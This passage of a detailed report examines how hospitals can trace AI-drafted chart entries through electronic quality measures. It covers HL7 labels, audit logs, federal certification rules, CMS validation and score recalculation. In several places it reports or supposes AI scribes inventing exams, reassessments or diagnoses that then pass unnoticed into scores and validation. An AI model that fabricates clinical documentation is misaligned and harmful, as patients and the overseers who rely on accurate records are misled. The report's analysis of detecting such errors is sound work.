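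    }
  ]
}
```

The target is the diagnosis. The agents are the scribe, which suggested it, and the physician, who verified it. The entities are the inputs the scribe used, namely its instructions (the prompt) and the transcript of the visit.

A Device resource describes the scribe, and its type must be "Artificial-Intelligence". The resource can give the product's name, version and manufacturer, and link to a model card, a document that explains details such as who built the model and what data it was trained on. HL7 supports model card formats from the AI company Hugging Face and the Coalition for Health AI, and lets the software developer choose between them.

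One Provenance record can cover several outputs. In HL7's fullest example, an AI system interprets a laboratory result and drafts a care plan in the same run, and a single record lists both outputs and the person who checked them. For an AI scribe, one record per visit could cover the blood pressure, the diagnosis and a referral. If the vendor later reports a fault in one version of its software, the hospital could search these records for every entry that version produced.

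Naming a verifier gives more information than the AIAST label can, but it shows only that the physician accepted responsibility. A Provenance record would list the same kind of verifier whether the physician studied the draft or approved it with little or no review.

HL7's list of contents also lacks the AI's original suggestion. If the scribe proposed an onset in 2027 and the physician changed it to 2019 before accepting, the Provenance record would point to the corrected diagnosis but not show the change. A hospital that wants to know how often its physicians correct the scribe has to store the drafts too.

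Prompts and transcripts are sensitive because they can contain most of what a patient disclosed at the visit, and HL7 advises protecting them accordingly. A hospital might keep the transcript in a restricted system and put only a reference to it in the Provenance record, but that reference is useless if someone deletes the transcript.

### What a missing label or record means

The current draft sorts its rules into requirements and options:

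| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| AIAST on any resource that AI produced or changed, even in part | Required |
| Inline label on the element that AI produced or changed | Optional |
| Provenance record | Optional, but must follow HL7's profile if someone creates one |
| Description of the AI system, model card and prompt | Optional |
| Ability of receiving software to recognize the label | Required |
| Ability of receiving software to use Provenance | Optional |

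An analyst can look for patient 7's Provenance record with the search `Provenance?target=Condition/suggested-2027&reason=AIAST`. An empty result means only that nobody recorded the details. The guide forbids receiving software to conclude from missing Provenance that AI was not involved. To show whether AI was involved, the guide relies on AIAST, which it calls the "authoritative, always-present indicator".

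That description holds for data from systems that follow the guide. In an ordinary hospital, a physician may have typed an unlabeled diagnosis, but it may also have come from an EHR that does not add labels, from pasted text, from a copy that lost its label, or from before the EHR began labeling. Suppose an AI scribe drafts 300 of a clinic's 1,000 blood pressure readings, spread evenly over 2027, and the EHR starts labeling on July 1. About 150 readings will carry the label, so an analyst who counts labels will report that AI drafted about 15 percent of the readings, when the true figure is 30 percent. The lineage map should therefore give the date each source began labeling its entries.

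The guide's requirements include no rule for removing the AIAST label after a clinician has rewritten everything the AI supplied. Keeping the label is the cautious choice, since the AI's draft may have influenced the rewrite. But if labels are never removed, a diagnosis that three specialists have since confirmed and reworded will carry the same label as an untouched AI suggestion.

### The guide's status

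HL7 has not published an official version of the guide. The ballot draft is dated December 9, 2025, and HL7 members voted on it in January 2026. HL7 classes it as a standard for trial use. The current build is a working copy that changes regularly and is labeled "not an authorized publication". The copy now online uses HL7's extensions package of October 28, 2026, so work on it has continued.

The code's location and the reason it counts as a security label are the same in both versions, although the ballot draft used the term "tagging" and the current build uses "labeling". The important change, as described earlier, is that HL7 dropped its experimental codes for human review and made AIAST mandatory.

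Losing those codes matters because an analyst who sees AIAST will usually want to know whether anyone checked the entry, and that information is now in an optional record. But software would probably have assigned the "reviewed" code whenever a clinician clicked "accept", and clinicians check drafts so unevenly that the code might have inspired too much confidence. One mandatory code is also easier for vendors to adopt than several finer ones that each vendor would interpret differently.

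The ballot draft covers only FHIR. HL7 says the draft does not yet support CDA, the document standard that QRDA files are based on, or the older HL7 version 2 messages that many hospital systems still exchange. The guide therefore has no instructions for a hospital submitting 2027 data in QRDA I on how to carry the label into the file.

No EHR vendor or hospital appears to have announced that it labels live patient records under the guide. The draft lists contributors from several organizations, including the Coalition for Health AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CMS. CMS's participation is encouraging, but having one contributor to a draft does not commit the agency to asking for labels. The AIAST code does not depend on the guide, so a vendor could start using it now.

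### What audit logs record

Hospitals keep audit logs mainly to find out who looked at or changed patients' data. A typical entry records the date and time, the user account, the patient, and the action, such as viewing, adding, changing or printing. Some EHRs also log the workstation, the field, and the values before and after a change.

How an AI tool appears in the audit log depends on how its output reaches the chart. If the tool writes through its own account, every entry under that account came from the tool, so the analyst has little more to do to identify its entries. If it connects through the EHR's FHIR interface, it may act with a clinician's permission, and the log may then list both the application and the clinician. If it only prepares drafts for a clinician to file, the log may record only the clinician's action.

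For patient 7, the relevant part of the log might look like this:

| Time | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Nurse | Opens the chart |
| 10:10 | Nurse | Files blood pressure, 144/86 |
| 10:20 | Scribe application | Reads the problem list |
| 10:22 | Physician | Adds essential hypertension |

The log attributes both clinical entries to people. The only trace of the scribe is that it read the problem list two minutes before the physician added the diagnosis. That timing suggests AI involvement, but the scribe may read every patient's problem list, and physicians often add diagnoses at about that point in a visit.

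To go further, the analyst needs the vendor's log, which might show that the scribe suggested essential hypertension with an onset in 2019 at 10:20 and that the physician accepted it at 10:22. The analyst can match entries in the two logs by patient, clinician, time and diagnosis code. A match is more reliable when more of these agree. Clocks in the two systems may differ slightly, so requiring identical times would miss some pairs.

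Matching by session alone is cruder. In the example of 1,000 blood pressures, of which the scribe drafted 300, an analyst might attribute to the scribe all 350 readings that nurses filed while it was recording. Of these, 290 were drafts and 60 were typed by nurses during the same visits. The method misses the other 10 drafts because nurses filed them after the recording ended. It puts the scribe's share at 35 percent, fairly close to the true 30 percent, but misclassifies 70 readings. That may be accurate enough to describe how much staff use a tool, but determining whether AI drafted a particular patient's reading requires a better match.

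### Drafts filed under a clinician's name

Drafts don't appear in the log because the EHR records values when a user files them. When a nurse accepts a blood pressure drafted by a scribe, the nurse's account files the value, just as it does when the nurse types the number. The log accurately records whose account filed the value, as it was built to do, but it doesn't show where the value came from.

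A hospital can use a simple test to find out whether its audit log distinguishes AI-drafted entries from typed ones. In a test copy of the EHR, a nurse types a reading for one fictitious patient and accepts an AI scribe's draft reading for a second. If the log entries differ only in the patient, value and time, the hospital cannot use the log to tell drafted readings from typed ones. The hospital should repeat the test for diagnoses and orders, since an EHR may log each kind of entry differently, and again after major software updates.

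An analyst may not question a measure's result until the following year, and by then the vendor's logs and recordings may be gone. The nurses' transcripts, for example, expire after 48 hours. The matching therefore has to run automatically soon after each visit, or the vendor has to keep a smaller record of what it suggested and when.

Note text can also provide evidence of AI involvement, because software can compare the final note with the AI's draft. Several of the studies described earlier could do this only because the drafts had been kept. Without the draft, an analyst can only guess from the writing style, and a clinician's edits, templates and copied passages make that guess less reliable.

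The percentages from such comparisons also depend on whether they are calculated from the draft or the final note. If an AI scribe drafts 300 words and the physician deletes 100 and adds 200, the physician has kept 67 percent of the draft (200 of 300 words), and AI wrote 50 percent of the final note (200 of 400 words). A study could report either figure as the share of AI text that survived.

Even a perfect text comparison is little help in tracing structured fields. If a 400-word note shares long passages with a draft, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a blood pressure is only two numbers, and a nurse who heard "144 over 86" would have typed exactly what the scribe drafted. To show that the scribe supplied the numbers, the hospital needs a record of the filing step.

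Medicare's WISeR pilot program, in which AI tools help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, shows the value of keeping the AI's output separate from the final decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, draws on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of 38 percentage points). Nobody could have calculated that figure if the program had stored only the final decisions. Similarly, a hospital that stores only the accepted diagnosis can't calculate how often clinicians changed what its AI scribe suggested.

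### What federal certification requires

Hospitals need certified EHR software to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, so certification rules could require vendors to record AI's involvement. The rules have never required this for individual entries, and the latest rule moves further away from AI transparency.

The rule is HTI-5, the October 2026 ONC final rule that, as noted earlier, favors FHIR. According to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), it removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises another seven. ONC had proposed removing 34. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and some amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

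HTI-5 drops the AI duties introduced by its predecessor, HTI-1. Since the start of 2025, developers that build predictive tools, such as sepsis warnings, into certified software have had to show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data trained it, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule ends both duties, along with the certification audits of how developers monitor models whose performance drifts.

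ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), adds that ONC had seen no benefits to justify the cost and thought the duties fell on a fairly small group of developers. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion across all its changes, including those to the model cards.

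According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams, who could compare a vendor's promises with the tool's later performance. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The critics' argument is stronger, because evidence that busy clinicians ignore a document does not show that it is useless to a purchasing committee. The EHR Association (2026), which represents EHR vendors, said it was still evaluating the rule but welcomed several of the changes.

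The loss matters less for tracing a quality score, though, because a lineage analyst needs to know which entries a tool wrote, and a model card describes only the tool itself. Even a complete card for patient 7's scribe would not have shown that the scribe suggested the diagnosis. The cards could have helped with the map's background notes, such as how the developer maintained a model. A hospital can still ask for that information, and Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requiring them again at every model update.

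### Audit logs, security tags and measure criteria in HTI-5

The proposal would have affected audit logs more seriously. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed "auditable events and tamper-resistance" and "audit report(s)" among the criteria to remove. The first requires software to log users' actions and protect the log from alteration, and the second requires it to let hospitals produce reports from the log. The final rule kept all 13 privacy and security criteria, including these two. The National Law Review had noted that ONC's reason for targeting the 13 was not that it cared less about protecting health information.

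Gayed reports that most commenters opposed the removal. Health care providers feared that they would have to verify these functions themselves and that developers might drop the functions to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried, since they have the least power to negotiate a contract. The same reasoning applies to model cards, though ONC accepted it in only one of the two cases. A large health system can probably insist on 31 attributes in its contract, but a rural hospital with 25 beds may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

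Certified software must therefore continue to log who added patient 7's diagnosis and when. The criteria do not require it to log whether the physician typed the diagnosis or accepted a suggestion, and a scribe from a separate company may not be certified. Alabama HIMSS, a state chapter of a health technology association, says certified decision-support modules must also meet the audit criteria from January 1, 2028. That schedule predates HTI-5, which revises the decision-support criterion, so vendors should confirm that it still applies.

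ONC had also proposed removing the criteria for sending and receiving security tags on summaries of care. These criteria concern tags that restrict the sharing of sensitive information in CDA documents. AIAST is also a security label, but software could pass the criteria without ever producing an AI label, so keeping or removing them would make little difference to AI labeling.

The proposal would have revised the criterion for reporting quality measure results and, from January 1, 2027, removed the one for filtering them. Filtering lets a practice break down its results by characteristics such as location or insurance, but not by AI involvement, though a filter for that would be very useful. Certified software should still have to record measure data and calculate results, because the ONC rule has sections on the reporting and filtering criteria but none on those two. ONC's *HTI-5 Final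 Rule* page links to a table of the final changes, which a hospital should check before assuming that its vendor will keep or drop the tag and filter functions.

### Keeping the label from entry to report

Under current rules and formats, a label on patient 7's diagnosis would probably disappear before it reached CMS. Each step between the chart and the report can lose it, and the necessary change is different at each one:

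| Step | How the label gets lost | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts or files a draft | The EHR stores it like a typed entry | The EHR adds AIAST automatically on acceptance |
| EHR copies data to the warehouse | The warehouse has no column for labels | A column or linked table stores the label and the original record's ID |
| Warehouse removes duplicates | One entry replaces several | The warehouse keeps every entry's ID and label |
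| Engine calculates the measure | The engine uses rebuilt records | The engine uses the original records or restores their labels |
| Hospital creates a QRDA I file | The format has no standard field for AI | HL7 defines one and CMS accepts it |
| Hospital creates an individual MeasureReport | The list of records is optional | CMS requires the list and the labeled records |
| Hospital sends only totals | Individual records drop out | The report includes counts by AI involvement |

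The first change matters most because later systems can preserve a label but can't reliably supply a missing one. It must also be automatic. If nurses had to tick a box whenever they accepted a draft, they would forget during busy shifts, and labels would be missing most often on the days when nurses paid the least attention to the drafts.

Provenance is harder to keep with a diagnosis than the label is, because it is a separate resource. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* describes two remedies. Software that retrieves a diagnosis can use a parameter called `_revinclude` to ask the server for any associated Provenance, or the EHR can put the Provenance inside the diagnosis so that both are exported as one record. The second method seems more robust for quality reporting, where data passes through several programs whose developers may not know about the parameter. However, a visit with five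 AI-drafted entries would need five nearly identical copies of the Provenance.

The MeasureReport would not normally inherit AIAST from its contents. HL7 requires the label on a resource that AI produced or changed. Under its ballot draft, simple calculations and data transformations may not count as AI, and an engine that counts patients is doing a simple calculation. A clinic could therefore send a report without the label even if AI had drafted every blood pressure used in it, although the lineage map would mark the rate as AI-writable. A recipient who checks only for a label on the report itself would miss AI's role in the underlying data.

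For totals, the simplest remedy would be an extra count for each population. A clinic with 130 patients in the numerator could report that the engine used at least one AI-labeled record for 45 of them. This would show CMS where AI-written entries are common without naming any patient or member of staff. Finding out how many of the 45 needed the labeled record to qualify would take a second calculation without the labeled data. CMS would have to define the count in the measure's specification, because the numbers would not be comparable if each hospital chose its own definition.

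## Measuring how far a score depends on AI-written data

How much AI-written entries change a hospital's scores depends on which patients the entries concern and how those patients would otherwise have counted. A hospital therefore cannot determine the effect just by identifying which entries AI wrote. For example, a thousand AI-drafted readings might leave a score unchanged, while 60 AI-drafted diagnosis codes might move it by three points.

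### How entries change the rate

In this example, a clinic reports CMS165, the blood pressure measure. The clinic and all the figures are invented. After exclusions, the denominator has 1,000 patients, and 650 of them have controlled blood pressure, so the clinic's rate is 65.0 percent. The clinic then installs an AI scribe. Each row below starts again from 650/1,000.

| Change in the chart | Calculation | Rate |
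|---|---|---|
| None | 650 / 1,000 | 65.0% |
| New codes exclude 60 patients, 50 of them uncontrolled | (650 − 10) / (1,000 − 60) = 640 / 940 | 68.1% |
| New diagnoses add 100 patients, 85 of them controlled | (650 + 85) / (1,000 + 100) = 735 / 1,100 | 66.8% |
| Lower readings replace 30 high ones | (650 + 30) / 1,000 = 680 / 1,000 | 68.0% |

Exclusions raise the rate when the excluded patients have worse results than those who remain. Here only 10 of the 60 excluded patients (17 percent) had controlled blood pressure. New diagnoses raise the rate when the patients they add have better results than average, which is quite likely if the uncoded patients were the milder cases. If only 65 of the 100 added patients had controlled blood pressure, the rate would stay at 65.0 percent. If all three changes happened, each to different patients, the clinic would report 755/1,040, or 72.6 percent.

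Any of these changes may be correct. The 60 patients may have been in hospice, or frail enough that the clinic should have excluded them. The 100 may have had hypertension for years without a code. The 30 high readings may have been typing errors, or staff may have taken a second, lower reading that nobody used to write down. If all the changes are correct, the accurate rate is 72.6 percent, not 65.0 percent. But the score would change by the same amount if the scribe had invented every entry. The clinic needs to know both how far the entries move the score and how often they are wrong.

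### Re-running the measure without AI-written entries

Calculating the measure twice is the most direct way to find out how far AI-written entries change its score. The analyst saves a fixed copy of the year's data, so that later edits cannot affect the comparison, and runs the official logic on it. The analyst then removes every entry that carries HL7's AIAST label, or that the vendor's log links to an AI draft, and runs the same version of the logic again.

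The list of patients whose status changed is more useful than the difference between the two rates, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the rate.

Deleting entries can mislead, however, because CMS165 uses the most recent reading. Suppose someone typed a patient's reading of 150/92 in February, and in November a nurse filed one of 128/78 that the scribe had drafted. Both are correct, because treatment lowered the patient's blood pressure between the two readings. If the analyst deletes the November reading, February's becomes the most recent and the patient counts as uncontrolled. A patient with no earlier reading would also count as uncontrolled, because the measure treats a missing reading that way. Neither result shows how the clinic would have scored without a scribe, since the nurse would almost certainly have typed 128/78.

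The error can be large. Suppose the scribe drafted the deciding reading for 200 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, and 150 of those 200 have controlled blood pressure. After the analyst deletes the drafted readings, 120 of the patients have an older reading to use, and 70 of those older readings are below 140/90. The other 80 patients have no reading left. The rate drops from 65.0 percent to (650 − 150 + 70) / 1,000, or 57.0 percent. Someone who saw only the two rates might conclude that the scribe had inflated the score by eight points, even though every reading it drafted could have been accurate.

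Deleting an AI-drafted hospice order returns an excluded patient to the denominator, which makes the recalculated score less accurate if the patient really is in hospice. Deleting a diagnosis can remove someone with real hypertension from the measure. It makes sense to run the test separately for readings, diagnoses and exclusions before removing everything at once, because the combined result doesn't show the effect of each.

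The test also misses AI-written entries that have no label, and it cannot restore an exam that the scribe left out. It is most convincing when no patient's result changes. If the labels are also reasonably complete, the score does not depend on the labeled entries, and the clinic can move on to another measure.

If a clinic has kept the scribe's original drafts, the analyst can restore the AI-written entries to their unedited values instead of deleting them, then recompute the score. The difference between this score and the real one shows how much the clinicians' edits changed the result.

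### Best-case and worst-case bounds

An alternative to deleting the entries is to treat them as unknown and calculate the lowest and highest scores they could allow. In the same clinic, 800 patients have results that do not rest on a scribe's reading, and 500 of them have controlled blood pressure. The other 200 could in principle be anything:

lowest possible rate = 500 / 1,000 = 50.0 percent

highest possible rate = (500 + 200) / 1,000 = 70.0 percent

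The reported 65.0 percent lies between these two bounds. The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of patients whose result depends on a reading that the scribe drafted. The bounds require no assumption about the scribe's accuracy, so they are hard to dispute. They are also very wide, because they allow for the implausible case that all 150 of the drafted low readings are false.

Checking a sample narrows the range a great deal. Suppose the clinic picks 100 of the 200 readings at random, compares them with the recordings, and finds that 2 were on the wrong side of 140/90. With 2 errors in 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate extends to about 7 percent, or 14 of the 200 patients. The clinic can then report a range from 636/1,000 (63.6 percent), if all 14 were wrongly counted as controlled, to 664/1,000 (66.4 percent), if all 14 were wrongly counted as uncontrolled.

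The highest and lowest possible rates are less obvious for exclusions, because exclusions also change the denominator. In the earlier example, new codes excluded 60 patients and left a rate of 640/940, or 68.1 percent. If all 60 exclusions were false, the rate would return to 65.0 percent. It would be lowest, at 640/990 (64.6 percent), if only the 50 uncontrolled patients were wrongly excluded, and highest, at 650/950 (68.4 percent), if only the 10 controlled patients were.

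### How CMS validates submitted data

CMS already checks a sample of hospitals' eCQM data each year, a process it calls validation. According to Quality Reporting Center's *FY 2028 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Guide* (2026), which a CMS support contractor publishes, CMS selects up to 200 hospitals at random and up to 200 more that meet targeting criteria. The inpatient payment system includes about 3,050 hospitals, according to CMS's *Supporting Statement*, so roughly 13 percent of them can be selected each year.

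CMS chooses up to 32 eCQM cases from each selected hospital, eight per quarter. The hospital has 30 days to send PDF copies of those patients' records to CMS's Clinical Data Abstraction Center. A reviewer there works out the measure result from the record and compares it with the result from the hospital's QRDA I file.

CMS has only just begun to tie payment to the accuracy of eCQM data, starting with data from 2025, which affects payments in fiscal year 2028. Under Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2027 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting (IQR) Program Guide*, a hospital met the eCQM requirement by sending all the requested records, and accuracy had a weight of zero. Hospitals now get separate scores for eCQMs and for measures abstracted from charts by hand, and they need at least 75 percent on both. In June 2026, CMS announced in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2029 Inpatient Hospitals Selected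 Randomly for Validation* (2026) that it had drawn the next random sample, for 2026 data.

The pass mark is easier to reach than it sounds. CMS does not apply it to the share of cases that match but to the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval around that share. Beatson and Heilman, in *Navigating CMS's 2025 eCQM Validation Changes*, a presentation for the quality-reporting company Medisolv, give the formula:

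score = p + 1.645 × √v, where v = [p(1 − p) / (n − 1)] × [(N − n) / N]

Here p is the share of cases that match, n is the number of cases CMS validates, and N is the number it could have chosen from. In the example, 2 of 4 cases match and the hospital had 100 eligible cases, which gives a variance v of 0.08 and a score of 96.5 percent.

With a full sample of 32, the allowance is smaller but still generous. A hospital with 1,000 eligible cases passes with 20 matches (62.5 percent), which give a score of 76.6 percent, and fails with 19, which give 73.7 percent. It could therefore pass with 12 of its 32 results wrong. The allowance is reasonable because a small sample can make an accurate hospital look bad by chance, but it makes a pass rather weak evidence that the data is accurate.

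### Extraction errors and false entries

Reviewers score the final result rather than the individual data elements, as Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of FY 2027 Inpatient Data Validation Efforts for Hospitals Selected Randomly* (2024) explains. If the file and the chart disagree about one element but the patient ends up in the same group, the case counts as a match.

Beatson and Heilman describe a typical mismatch. A hospital's file counts a patient in the numerator of an opioid prescribing measure because the patient went home with two opioids. The reviewer finds a note in the chart about methadone treatment for addiction, which excludes the patient from the measure. The treatment was recorded only in the note's text, not in a coded field. Validation is good at finding this kind of error and could also find wrong mappings and records that the export dropped. It could have caught the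 fault at Memorial Hermann, where radiology reports described blood clots that the eCQM could not recognize.

Now suppose an AI tool suggests cancer-related pain, another exclusion from the same measure, for a patient who does not have cancer. The physician accepts the suggestion, and the QRDA I file excludes the patient. The reviewer opens the PDF, finds the diagnosis and excludes the patient too, so the case is a match.

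The reviewer has few ways to discover the error. According to the Quality Reporting Center, the abstraction center does not access hospitals' EHRs remotely, so its staff cannot look up who or what added the diagnosis. Another part of the chart might contradict the diagnosis, but if the same scribe drafted the note, the note could easily repeat the mistake. A tool that fills in both the note and the coded field makes them more consistent, which could raise a hospital's validation score even when both are wrong.

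One of CMS's targeting criteria might indirectly draw attention to AI tools. According to its supporting statement, CMS can select hospitals with "rapidly changing data patterns", which a new AI scribe could well produce. Selection would still lead only to a comparison between the file and the chart.

Hospitals must also acknowledge each year that their data is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. A hospital that has never checked its scribe's entries can sign this in good faith, because it does not know of any errors. None of this applies to CMS165, because the program validates only inpatient measures.

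### How well electronic measures match the chart

CMS compared files with charts for several years before the results counted. Beatson and Heilman report that the files matched the charts in about 90 percent of cases overall. Average agreement by measure ranged from about 84 percent, for blood-thinning drugs after a stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, to 94 percent, for early clot prevention in stroke patients.

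About one result in ten was therefore wrong or unsupported by the chart, whether or not AI had written anything. If a clinic re-runs a measure without the AI-written entries and the score changes by one point, extraction errors may be the more urgent problem.

Smaller practices have had more trouble. *Generating and Reporting Electronic Clinical Quality Measures from Electronic Health Records* (Richardson, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which substantial proportions of primary care eCQMs were incomplete or incorrect. It also cites a survey of 1,181 practices, almost 20 percent of which could not produce eCQM reports.

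Their own study draws on 17 interviews from EvidenceNOW, a federally funded project to improve heart care in small and medium-sized practices. Seven regional cooperatives, each with about 250 practices, tried to collect measures of blood pressure control, aspirin use, cholesterol management and help with quitting smoking. Some planned to rely on the practices' EHRs and others on outside organizations to calculate the measures. All seven ended up using both because neither worked well enough alone. They also had to plan time to validate the measures at each practice. The interviews took place in 2018 and software has improved since, but practices still configure their EHRs differently.

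A clinic that audits its AI scribe should check typed entries in the same way, because people make errors too. If 3 percent of the scribe's readings are wrong but 5 percent of typed readings are, the scribe is more accurate.

### AI tools that calculate measures from notes

Some measures still require a person to read the chart. The main one for hospitals is SEP-1, which records whether patients with severe sepsis received a set of treatments and tests on time. An abstractor reviews each chart using a 63-step process, and the case fails the whole measure if any required step in the patient's care was missed. SEP-1 is separate from the sepsis death measure that CMS is testing.

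Reading charts is expensive. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, October 2024) cites an estimate that one American hospital spent more than $5 million and 100,000 hours of work on quality reporting of all kinds in 2022. The researchers tested whether a language model could do the SEP-1 abstraction.

The system retrieves the patient's data, mostly through FHIR. Ordinary rules check the structured facts, such as vital signs and laboratory values. When a step depends on the text of a note, the system searches the notes for the six most relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with CMS's guidelines. The model's answer then goes back into the 63-step process.

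The researchers compared the system with people on 100 cases that the University of California San Diego's hospitals had reported to CMS in early 2022. The system and the people put 90 cases in the same category (pass, fail or not in the measure). A physician reviewed the other 10 and found that the people had made the mistake in 4. The physician also checked a random tenth of the 90 agreed cases and found no errors. If the people were right in the remaining 6 disagreements, and both were right whenever they agreed, the system classified 94 cases correctly and the people 96.

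The rates differed more than the individual results suggest. The system passed 19 of 39 eligible patients (48.7 percent), while the people had passed 16 of 38 (42.1 percent). Switching from the people to the system would have raised the hospitals' score by 6.6 percentage points with the same patients and care. A hospital that brings in an AI abstractor should therefore run both methods in parallel for a while and mark the date of the change on its dashboard.

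The study used a small open model that ran on a single graphics processor. Today's models are far more capable, so the reading errors here are weak evidence of how often a current system would misread a chart.

AI abstraction could spread to eCQMs as well. Quality Reporting Center says that hospitals may use abstraction to put data into their certified software, which then produces the QRDA I files. Its guide does not mention AI, but a hospital could see an AI abstractor as a cheaper way to do this. The text of visit notes, which now seldom affects an eCQM directly, would then become an input. The lineage map would need a row for a scribe that only drafts notes and another for the tool that reads them.

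### When AI both writes and reads the note

For some patients in septic shock, SEP-1 requires a record that a clinician reassessed their fluid status and circulation. Studies have found AI scribes documenting physical examinations that never took place, and a scribe could likewise add a sentence about a reassessment that never happened. An AI abstractor that works perfectly would count the step as done. If the case met every other requirement, the false sentence would change its result from fail to pass.

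A human abstractor would make the same mistake, because both see only the note. A study like that of Boussina and colleagues, which compares an AI abstractor with a person, can therefore test how well the AI reads notes but not whether the notes are accurate. If 5 of 100 notes contained an invented reassessment, the two could agree on all 100 cases and both be wrong about 5. The notes in their study also date from early 2022, before AI scribes were common, so people almost certainly wrote them.

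Using AI both to write notes and to abstract them may add problems. Two tools built on the same model might misinterpret an abbreviation in the same way, so a second AI reading would offer less protection than it seems to. The scribe may also write in full, standard sentences that an abstractor can process more easily than a physician's shorthand. More patients would then pass the measure without either tool making an error, because the old notes had obscured care that patients actually received. A vendor that sells both products could also adjust the scribe's wording to match what its abstractor detects, which would be much harder to defend.

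On the other hand, an AI abstractor can read every chart, while SEP-1 reporting usually relies on a monthly sample. It can also compare sources that a busy person would not have time to check. The San Diego system already had access to both notes and structured data. A hospital could have such a system flag notes that describe stable blood pressure when the bedside monitor recorded something else. The monitor's readings do not come from the note, so they would be an independent check on the scribe.

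### Checks with independent data

The best evidence about entries that AI can write or influence comes from data outside its control. Each source of such data has gaps, so an AI-written entry that disagrees with one is not always wrong.

| Independent source | What it can help check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory feed | Codes for kidney failure or diabetes | Some patients have no test, and treatment can bring results back to normal |
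| Pharmacy fills | Diagnoses of hypertension or dementia | Many drugs treat several conditions, and some purchases never reach the data |
| Device readings | Blood pressures that a scribe drafted | Blood pressure varies within minutes, and staff may not use the device for everyone |
| Death records | Hospice orders and advanced illnesses | Records arrive late, and someone has to match them to the right chart |

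Laboratory results are a good way to find implausible diagnoses. If a patient has a new code for stage 5 kidney disease and a normal kidney function test from the same month, someone should review the chart. The patient may still belong outside the measure, since a person with a successful kidney transplant can meet the exclusion despite fairly good results.

Pharmacy data can reduce chart review. Suppose that 70 of the 100 newly diagnosed patients in the first example had filled prescriptions for blood pressure drugs before the clinic began using the scribe. Their diagnoses are plausible, although some of these drugs also treat heart failure or prevent migraines. The other 30 diagnoses may still be correct, because people with mild hypertension often take no drugs and fills paid for in cash may be missing from the data. But the clinic can start by reviewing those 30 charts instead of all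 100. It should count only fills that came before the scribe suggested the diagnosis. A later fill may have followed from an order that the scribe drafted, so it is AI-influenced and cannot confirm the diagnosis.

Comparing the scribe's blood pressure readings with the monitor's works better across many patients than for one, because two correct readings of the same person can easily differ by several points. With several hundred pairs of readings from the same visits, an analyst can see whether the scribe's readings fall just below 140 more often than the monitor's. But nurses who repeat only the monitor's high readings by hand can produce the same pattern, even without a scribe.

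Death records could help show whether a clinic has started to exclude the wrong patients, but the clinic would have to wait months for the data and then still review charts. If many of the new hospice orders were mistakes, patients with those orders would tend to live longer than hospice patients did before the clinic adopted the scribe. They would also tend to live longer if physicians had begun to refer people to hospice earlier, which is often good care.

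A score can depend on AI-written data even when one of its elements does not. In the sepsis death measure, for example, an AI tool can still affect the predicted deaths. Insurance claims are also a doubtful check, because AI coding software may have chosen the codes. According to Quality Reporting Center, all the information in a claims-based measure comes from the hospital's own claims.

The elements most exposed to AI writing are harder to check because they often have no independent source. No laboratory or device can confirm that a physician discussed a patient's wishes for future care, that an older patient is frail, or that staff made a follow-up plan for depression. A hospital has to check these by going back to recordings of the visits or asking the patients.

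### Keeping a map or auditing once a year

A practical objection to this work is that a lineage map goes out of date quickly, and a hospital might learn more for less money by auditing a sample of charts once a year.

The measures change often. Hospitals had to report six eCQMs for 2025 and eight for 2026. CMS has since decided to require a malnutrition eCQM and drop two on preventing blood clots, both starting in 2028 according to Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*. A hospital that mapped the two clot measures this year will soon have no use for most of that work. Value sets also change every year, and vendors can update a scribe at any time.

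As an invented example, suppose a map covers eight measures with 15 rows each, or 120 rows in total. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to recheck a row, a full review takes 20 hours, and four reviews a year take 80. An audit of 150 charts at 20 minutes each takes 50 hours. The audit takes less time than the four reviews, and it also produces an error rate, which a map cannot provide. Building the map would take much longer than reviewing it, because the analyst has to find the people who know how each field works.

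But many hospitals need most of the map anyway. To prepare for CMS's validation, Beatson and Heilman advise hospitals to keep a table that lists, for each data element, where in the EHR staff record it, who records it, whether the field is structured and how it maps to standard codes. The advice is sensible, though their company has an interest in it because it sells help with this work. Adding columns for the AI path and the label would turn the table into a basic lineage map.

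An audit without a map also tends to sample too few of the records that AI-written data could have affected. If the invented clinic drew 100 of its 1,000 patients at random, it could expect to find only about 6 of the 60 whom new codes had excluded, too few to judge whether the exclusions were sound. A random sample can also miss rare errors. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. An auditor who knows which fields the scribe can write to can draw extra cases from those fields, especially from the excluded patients.

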